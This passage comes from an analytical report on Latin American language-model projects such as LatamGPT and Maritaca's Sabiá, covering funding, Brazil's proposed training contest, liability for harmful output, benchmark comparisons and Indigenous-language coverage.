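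Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, gave a more practical defence in a Wired interview that Rivero quotes. He said Latin Americans "cannot sit around waiting" for foreign companies to ask what they need, and compared the region's researchers to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging without a scanner. He would count it as a success if organisations had applied the technology by 2030, for example in education. Rivero largely agrees that the project may do the most good by training people. That is a strong argument for having a team that can train models, but a weaker one for any particular hospital or school to use LatamGPT.

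Before the launch, Brookings raised the problem of upkeep. Models need constant updating, the best researchers leave for better pay, and developers won't build on a model until it has users, who won't come until the tools are better. It pointed to Singapore's regional model, SEA-LION, as evidence that such efforts succeed with centralised governance and deep resources, which Latin America mostly lacks. CENIA does provide a central organisation, but the budget figures support the rest of the criticism. In *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano*, a commentary for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) uses the launch to ask which steps the region should prioritise.

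### Nogueira's plan for Brazil

Nogueira wants Brazil to spend R$266 million over 18 months on a contest to train models from scratch. Twenty teams would get R$4 million each for the first six months. The best eight would then get R$12 million each, and the best three of those would get R$30 million each.

Even the first step's R$4 million, about $800,000, is more than CENIA's entire starting budget for LatamGPT. Nogueira based the sum on running 32 B200 chips for six months at $5 an hour each. That would cost about R$3.5 million, leaving roughly R$500,000 for salaries and data. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips could do about 3.6 times as much computation as LatamGPT's continued pre-training used. The teams would still produce only small models, with a few billion parameters, because they would be training from scratch.

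Nogueira gives two main reasons not to simply download foreign models. The first is quality, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in Maritaca's tests. He also cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the claim that the gap is widening, but his caption to the centre's chart says only that the gap "has held".

The second part concerns supply. Nogueira thinks that companies such as DeepSeek will eventually have to make money and will then stop giving away their best models. That may be right, and Brazil would need years to prepare for it. But a government that has already downloaded a strong model keeps it, so the danger is that it would gradually fall behind rather than suddenly lose access. The plan would not close that gap, because a team that won all three rounds would receive R$46 million (about $9 million), less than a tenth of Nogueira's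 own minimum for building a frontier model from scratch. He accepts this and says that the aim is to develop skilled people and working methods. The proposal is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't by itself give São Paulo's courts a replacement for OpenAI.

Three frontier language models would choose the teams. They would score publications and citations per member, stars on public code, downloads of open models and other evidence of experience, all dated no later than May 2026. Nogueira argues that a public scoring guide leaves less room for favouritism than a closed committee. Teams could appeal to a human committee, each member of which would need more than 2,000 recent citations in deep learning. He names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the frontier companies, so American models would probably choose the teams meant to end Brazil's dependence on them. A fixed, published set of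 prompts would reduce the risk of manipulation, but scoring by citations would still favour people who are already well known.

The scoring of later rounds also has a weakness. Each first-round team would write a test, and the organisers would add ten public ones, making thirty in all. A team could train its model to excel on the test it wrote. With thirty tests the advantage would be small, but the second round would have only eighteen, and a few points could decide who gets R$30 million.

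Maritaca would be an obvious applicant, and Nogueira names it among the laboratories to fund. The criteria suit it, since averages per person favour small, research-heavy teams and Nogueira describes himself as one of Brazil's most cited computer scientists. Winning would also bring priority for federal contracts, and so the kind of large customer Maritaca needs. Under his rules, code and data methods would stay private, and an outside auditor bound to secrecy would check that the results could be reproduced. Brazil would therefore pay for knowledge that other Brazilian teams couldn't read. Nogueira argues that compulsory openness would drive away the most experienced companies. This is probably true of Maritaca, which he says wouldn't take part if it had to publish its training code.

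Nogueira prefers a contest to a consortium because a single team can fall behind without losing to a rival, and because large partners tend to form a committee in which nobody leads. LatamGPT's missed launch date is consistent with this view, but its partners contributed documents that a competing company might never have obtained. South Korea, the example Nogueira follows, combined the two approaches by having consortia compete. It chose five from fifteen applicants, cut them to three in January 2026 and budgeted about $160 million, three times as much as his plan.

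### Public money in Brazil and the Serpro award

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024–2028 (PBIA) includes about R$23 billion of planned investment, and Nogueira's contest would take a little over 1% of that. He says the PBIA originally proposed R$1 billion for training a national language model, nearly four times what he is asking for. La Nación (2025) puts the plan at about $4 billion and mentions it as Brazilian backing for LatamGPT, but this is Brazil's budget for its own AI plan and shouldn't be added to CENIA's.

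Many different bodies make decisions about public AI in Brazil. Federal ministries oversee the PBIA, universities choose their own research models, and the government of Piauí runs SoberanIA, with the federal computing laboratory and two ministries as possible partners. A new governor could end SoberanIA without affecting the others. The drawback is that several public bodies may pay for the same work.

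A system can be called sovereign even if its supplier is foreign-owned. In June 2026 the state company Serpro made an award to MeetKai Brasil, the local arm of a Los Angeles company. Serpro can still run the system on its own premises and keep citizens' data there, which meets one common definition of sovereignty. It doesn't meet Nogueira's, because the parent company is subject to American law. Yet his contest wouldn't exclude such a supplier. Any company with an active Brazilian registration number is eligible, whoever owns it, and the rule about Brazilian staff applies only to teams that enter as international companies.

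### Who answers for harmful output

Suppose a town council builds a benefits assistant on LatamGPT, and it wrongly tells a woman that she can't claim. Meta's licence disclaims responsibility for what the base model produces, and CENIA's model card leaves content filters and monitoring to whoever deploys the model. So responsibility falls to the council, which may have one computer technician and no means of testing a 70-billion-parameter network. If CENIA later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

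If the council used Sabiá, it could complain to the supplier, Maritaca. Maritaca can correct the model for all its customers at once or close the account of someone who abuses it. How much it would owe the council or the woman depends on the contract. Under its privacy policy, Maritaca discards requests and answers once it has replied, which makes an investigation harder, so a council that wants to be able to reconstruct a bad decision must keep its own records.

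Maritaca has published little about safety testing. Laitz and colleagues used six groups of tests for Sabiá-4, but none is devoted to safety, such as whether the model refuses to help with fraud or gives dangerous medical advice. *Maritaca's Blog* lists a test for bias and a study that uses controlled experiments to measure how far language models can sway people's opinions. Both subjects matter for a model that governments may use to talk to citizens. But such research is different from a published safety test that every new Sabiá must pass before release, which a public buyer could require in its contract.

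## Whether local training produces better local knowledge

LatamGPT and Sabiá-4 have each beaten newer or more expensive foreign models on some local questions and lost to them on others. Whether that counts as success depends on what the developers mean when they promise to represent a culture.

### Four meanings of representation

The promise of better local knowledge can refer to speech. A model fluent in local speech recognizes sarcasm in a WhatsApp message and doesn't answer a Chilean in the Spanish of Madrid. The promise can also refer to facts, such as which Mexican state a dish comes from, or to institutions, such as which federal law a clause belongs to. It can also mean that the people a model describes have a say in how developers build it. This last sense is separate from the others, because a company in California could make a model that passes every test of Peruvian slang and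 history without consulting any Peruvians.

LatamGPT's promoters and admirers have made three of these claims. Brookings complained that foreign models default to Iberian phrases and misread local acronyms, which is partly a claim about speech. CENIA's chief executive, Rodrigo Durán, made the claim about facts when he told La Nación why AI models make more mistakes about Latin America, as Bove reported. President Boric's remark at the launch about being "at the table" suggests the claim about having a say. CENIA also wanted to stop depictions of Latin America from always "looking the same", according to AFP, which is a claim about stereotypes that a quiz on facts doesn't measure.

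Maritaca's main claims are that its models know Brazilian institutions, especially law, and are fluent in Brazilian Portuguese. It doesn't offer Brazilians a say in its models, except as customers. GAIA's developers concentrate on language. SoberanIA's claim is more about who controls the platform than about what the model can answer.

### What LatamGPT gained

Vladimir Araujo ran the main public test of LatamGPT in June 2026. His *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* compared it with three other instruction-tuned models, using only questions in Spanish.

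| Test | LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, users' questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench, emotional reasoning | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
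| HeadQA, medical exams | 51.2 | 50.4 | Invalid | 52.0 |

(Gemma scored about 21 on HeadQA, worse than guessing, and Araujo treats this as a fault in the test.)

CENIA generated CHOCLO's 104,847 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. The questions cover subjects such as food, wildlife, geography and public figures. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded each answer on whether it meant the same as the reference answer.

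LatamGPT answered about 2,000 more questions correctly than Llama. With so many questions, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a small gain for 300 billion tokens of extra training. LatamGPT still got three-fifths of the questions wrong, including 40% of those marked easy.

Model size may explain much of what looks like an effect of local training. Llama and LatamGPT have more than twice as many parameters as Gemma and Qwen, and larger models generally retain more obscure facts. Araujo argues that Gemma and Qwen trail because their training data never included the relevant facts, but that can't be the whole explanation. Llama wasn't trained on CENIA's regional text either, yet it scored 6.3 points higher than Gemma, which is most of LatamGPT's 8.2-point lead.

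The results on Trueque are less favorable to LatamGPT. For six months CENIA collected questions and answers from Latin Americans who used its chat site, Copuchat, and then cleaned and filtered them. The team gathered about 2,000 pairs, and Araujo used a trial version with 500. LatamGPT answered 13 more of those 500 questions correctly than Llama, a difference that could easily be chance, while Gemma answered 64 more correctly than LatamGPT. CHOCLO is much larger, but Trueque's questions are probably closer to what people would ask a public chatbot.

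Both tests come from the organisation that trained the model. The training corpus is unreleased, so outsiders can't check whether it contains the same facts as CHOCLO in nearly the same words. The grader may also reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, though it applied the same standard to all four models. Because Araujo tested only in Spanish, his results can't show whether LatamGPT improved at answering questions about Brazil in Portuguese.

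Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024) found in *BertaQA* that continued pre-training in Basque significantly improved models' answers about Basque culture. Basque has far less text online than Spanish, so a Basque project probably has more to gain from each new document than a Spanish one.

### What it lost

The drop in performance on academic questions looks like catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. Different subjects share weights within a network. The weights that help it predict a sentence about Peruvian history may also help it with algebra, and training on new text adjusts them only to reduce the error on that text.

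Write L_old for the error on the old kind of text, L_new for the error on the new kind and η for the learning rate. One small training step changes the old error by approximately:

−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on Latin American text also lowers the old error, so the model's other abilities improve. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the old error rises, and a higher learning rate makes it rise more. Mixing in some of the old kind of text, as CENIA did with science and mathematics, brings the old error back down.

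Under the heading of catastrophic forgetting, Florez's slides show a CENIA model's score falling from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These scores may come from a trial run rather than the released model. They also aren't comparable with Araujo's 45.8, which is a score on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam with more options per question.

Araujo's comparison can't isolate the effect of forgetting. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo called the Llama he tested LatamGPT's "base", but his fuller account identifies it as the Instruct version, which Meta had already tuned to follow requests. CENIA started from the untuned version and did its own fine-tuning. The gap of nearly 16 points therefore combines the effect of CENIA's continued pre-training with the difference between Meta's fine-tuning and CENIA's. Araujo doubts that the missing Meta tuning explains much of the gap,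 because that tuning raised Llama's MMLU score only from 79.3 to 83.6. His argument is good, but it doesn't rule out damage from CENIA's own fine-tuning.

Some of the gap may also come from the form of the answers. In MMLU-ProX and the mathematics test, a model has to write out its answer, and a correct answer in the wrong format scores nothing. HeadQA normally compares only the probabilities a model gives to the options, and LatamGPT scored about the same as Llama on it. A user also reports on Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page that the model gets stuck repeating a word when used through an API. Problems like these would be easier to fix than forgetting. CENIA could settle much of the question by publishing the weights from before fine-tuning, which weren't on that page in late July.

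### What Maritaca's tests found

Maritaca's scores rose most in operating other software and recognising federal laws between Sabiá-3.1 and Sabiá-4, and much less elsewhere, according to results Laitz and colleagues published in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro has two columns because Google lets users choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Test | Sabiá-3.1 | Sabiá-4 | Gemini 3 Pro, low effort | Gemini 3 Pro, high effort |
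|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian federal laws (%) | 77.8 | 97.4 | 74.9 | 88.6 |
| Bar-exam writing (out of 10) | 7.21 | 7.49 | 9.05 | 8.90 |
| Judges' exam writing (out of 10) | 4.97 | 5.08 | 7.79 | 7.48 |
| Thirteen multiple-choice exams (%) | 82.4 | 86.6 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| Portuguese conversation (% of wins against GPT-4o) | 44.6 | 53.8 | 70.8 | 68.1 |
| Operating software and searching the web (%) | 43.1 | 72.2 | 90.4 | 90.1 |

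The law test gives the model an excerpt and asks which of five laws it comes from, or names a law and asks which excerpt belongs to it. Sabiá-4 made about an eighth as many mistakes as its predecessor, Sabiá-3.1, and beat every foreign model in the comparison. The bar-exam test has 105 questions that require an essay or a legal document, which a grader marks by the official guidelines. On this test, Sabiá-4 scored only 0.28 points out of 10 higher than Sabiá-3.1. Besides recognising statutes, lawyers need to work out which one applies to a client's problem and argue from it, and Gemini was clearly better at that.

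Sabiá-4 beat the Chinese open-weight models Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 on the bar exam, where they scored between 6.33 and 6.62. In February, this mattered to a law office choosing between installing a free model and paying Maritaca, but it may not now. Some of the advantage may come from Sabiá-4's undisclosed base model.

The conversation test, BRACEval, contains 150 exchanges on subjects from Brazilian culture to coding. Maritaca's smaller and cheaper Sabiazinho-4 won 66.0% of its comparisons, while Sabiá-4 won 53.8%. The score probably depends a good deal on style, so it is weak evidence about either model's knowledge of Brazil.

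Maritaca's later reasoning model came closer to its foreign rivals. In mid-2026, Maritaca AI reported these averages over eleven tests, along with what it cost to run them all:

| Model | Average, all eleven tests | Average, seven public tests | Everyday Portuguese | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá 4 Thinking | 90.8% | 91.2% | 94.6% | R$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 94.0% | 97.6% | R$281 |
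| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% | R$449 |
| Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 94.5% | 97.8% | R$590 |

The column for public tests leaves out the four tests that Maritaca marks as internal, which widens Sabiá's deficit from about two points to about three. Sabiá and GPT-5.4 have the same average, 86.7%, on the three legal tests, all internal, although Maritaca says that Sabiá leads in law. Sabiá did lead in drafting legal documents, with 77.7% against 75.9% for the next best model. GPT-5.4 graded that test and its answers came last, so the grading evidently didn't favour them.

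The everyday Portuguese scores come from Sotaques Digitais ("digital accents"), a set of 90 situations involving irony, idioms and regional expressions of the kind people use on social media. Maritaca calls it the test closest to how Brazilians write. Sabiá scored slightly below all three foreign models, though every score was high. On this test, a company that wants a chatbot to understand Brazilian irony and idioms has no reason to prefer Sabiá except its price.

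Sabiá cost 27% less to run than Gemini and 65% less than Opus, including the cost of the text each model generated while working out its answers. For a court sorting millions of documents, those savings could easily outweigh two points of accuracy. However, Maritaca ran all these tests itself, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so a buyer in December 2026 would need to repeat the comparison.

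### The missing shared test

Nobody seems to have published a test of Sabiá and LatamGPT on the same questions. The most suitable existing benchmark is LatamQA, which *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* introduced in March 2026. It has 23,499 multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles about 20 countries, and is available in Spanish, Portuguese and English. LatamGPT's row in the results table is blank, with a note that scores would follow, and Sabiá isn't included.

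Testing a model on the whole set would cost little. If each question takes 200 tokens, the set comes to 4.7 million tokens. Maritaca would charge about R$2.35 for that much input to S5, or R$23.50 for Sabiá 4, plus a modest sum for the answers.

LatamQA supports Durán's complaint about foreign models. Every model tested did better on questions about Spain than on those about Spanish-speaking Latin America. The gap was 2.2 points for Mistral-large, a French model, and 9.4 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese one. Easier questions about Spain could explain some of the gap, but the fact that every model did better on Spain fits the idea that their training text covers it better.

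There is much less evidence that a specialised model closes the gap. PatagonIA, the model for Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Latin American questions in Spanish, compared with 83.9% for Mistral-medium and 81.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers write that it doesn't outperform either model, although it scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the questions concern countries other than Chile, so PatagonIA may do better on questions about Chile.

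Evidence on the smaller Brazilian models is even thinner. GAIA's developers trained Gemma 3 4B on about 13 billion more tokens of Portuguese. They then restored its ability to follow instructions by adding to its weights the difference between the weights of Google's instruction-tuned and untuned models. According to Google DeepMind, which published no figures, GAIA did better than the original Gemma in internal tests on Brazil's national school-leaving exam and on a test of whether Portuguese sentences have similar meanings or follow from one another. A municipal audit court in Goiás observed that GAIA explained the context of a question more fully than the original Gemma and added fewer unrelated details. This is encouraging, but it is only one office's impression. Lumi has no confirmed scores.

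### Data or models

Araujo thinks LatamGPT's data may be its most lasting contribution. He argues that new open-weight models will soon replace any set of weights, whereas a good regional corpus can improve all the new models. Developers could also supply local documents through retrieval, without changing the weights.

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) provides the best support for this argument. Barrière works partly at CENIA. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B, a model with less than a twentieth of LatamGPT's parameters, on 5,848 questions from LatamQA. On its own, the model answered 60.2% correctly. The researchers then split the Wikipedia articles behind the questions into passages of up to 512 tokens. With each question, they gave the model the five passages that software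 ranked closest to it in meaning. Accuracy rose to 93.4%. In a smaller trial on literature in Portuguese, it rose from 53.4% to 93.2%.

That is a far larger gain than LatamGPT made on CHOCLO, and the passages and question came to about 2,800 tokens, which cost less than a fifth of a centavo at S5's price. But the two gains aren't directly comparable. The researchers wrote every question from an article in the library, so the answer was always there, whereas a real user may ask about something that no document covers. They also chose a weak model to leave room for improvement, and with only four options, a partly relevant passage can be enough to eliminate the wrong ones.

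The experiment also depends on Wikipedia, which covers Latin American culture unevenly. The researchers' collection had 1,306 articles on music and 140 on crafts. They acknowledge that it underrepresents traditions passed on by speech or practice, and neither retrieval nor continued pre-training can supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

Retrieval is also less useful for speech and stereotypes. If someone asks for a story about a Chilean family, the software may not look anything up, and the model will rely on whatever it learned about Chile in training. Changing the weights could help, though CENIA hasn't shown that LatamGPT's stories are any better.

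Supporters of the model also point to the skills people gain by building one. Aspillaga, speaking for the project in Context's *How Latam-GPT is building culturally relevant AI for the region*, said that adapting existing techniques was still feasible but might not be in five years, and that training now "lets us start building our own know-how".

Araujo is probably right that the data will outlast the weights, but he goes too far when he calls it an asset that "doesn't expire". Officials and laws change, and once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test. Until CENIA releases the corpus, other developers can test their models on its questions but can't train on its library records.

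### Indigenous languages

LatamGPT's descriptions differ most from the released model in their promise of Indigenous languages. The model card on Hugging Face lists Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages and warns of limited performance in any other. It mentions Indigenous peoples as a subject of the training data. A model can therefore state in Spanish that a *machi* is a Mapuche healer and still fail to answer a question in Mapudungun, the Mapuche language.

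Araujo says the corpus includes Indigenous languages, and Brookings described a corpus of more than 1,500 languages. The October 2026 figures reported by TeleSemana cover only Spanish and Portuguese. The corpus may well include some Indigenous text, but a few documents wouldn't make a model fluent, and CENIA doesn't claim they did.

Interpreters of Nahuatl and other languages helped test existing AI tools and expose their gaps for the Inter-American Development Bank's study *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*. This also gave speakers some say in what counts as a good answer. Copuchat did something similar for Spanish speakers, since its users supplied the questions that became Trueque. In both cases people helped judge AI, but that gives them much less control than deciding what goes into a model or whether it should include their language at all.
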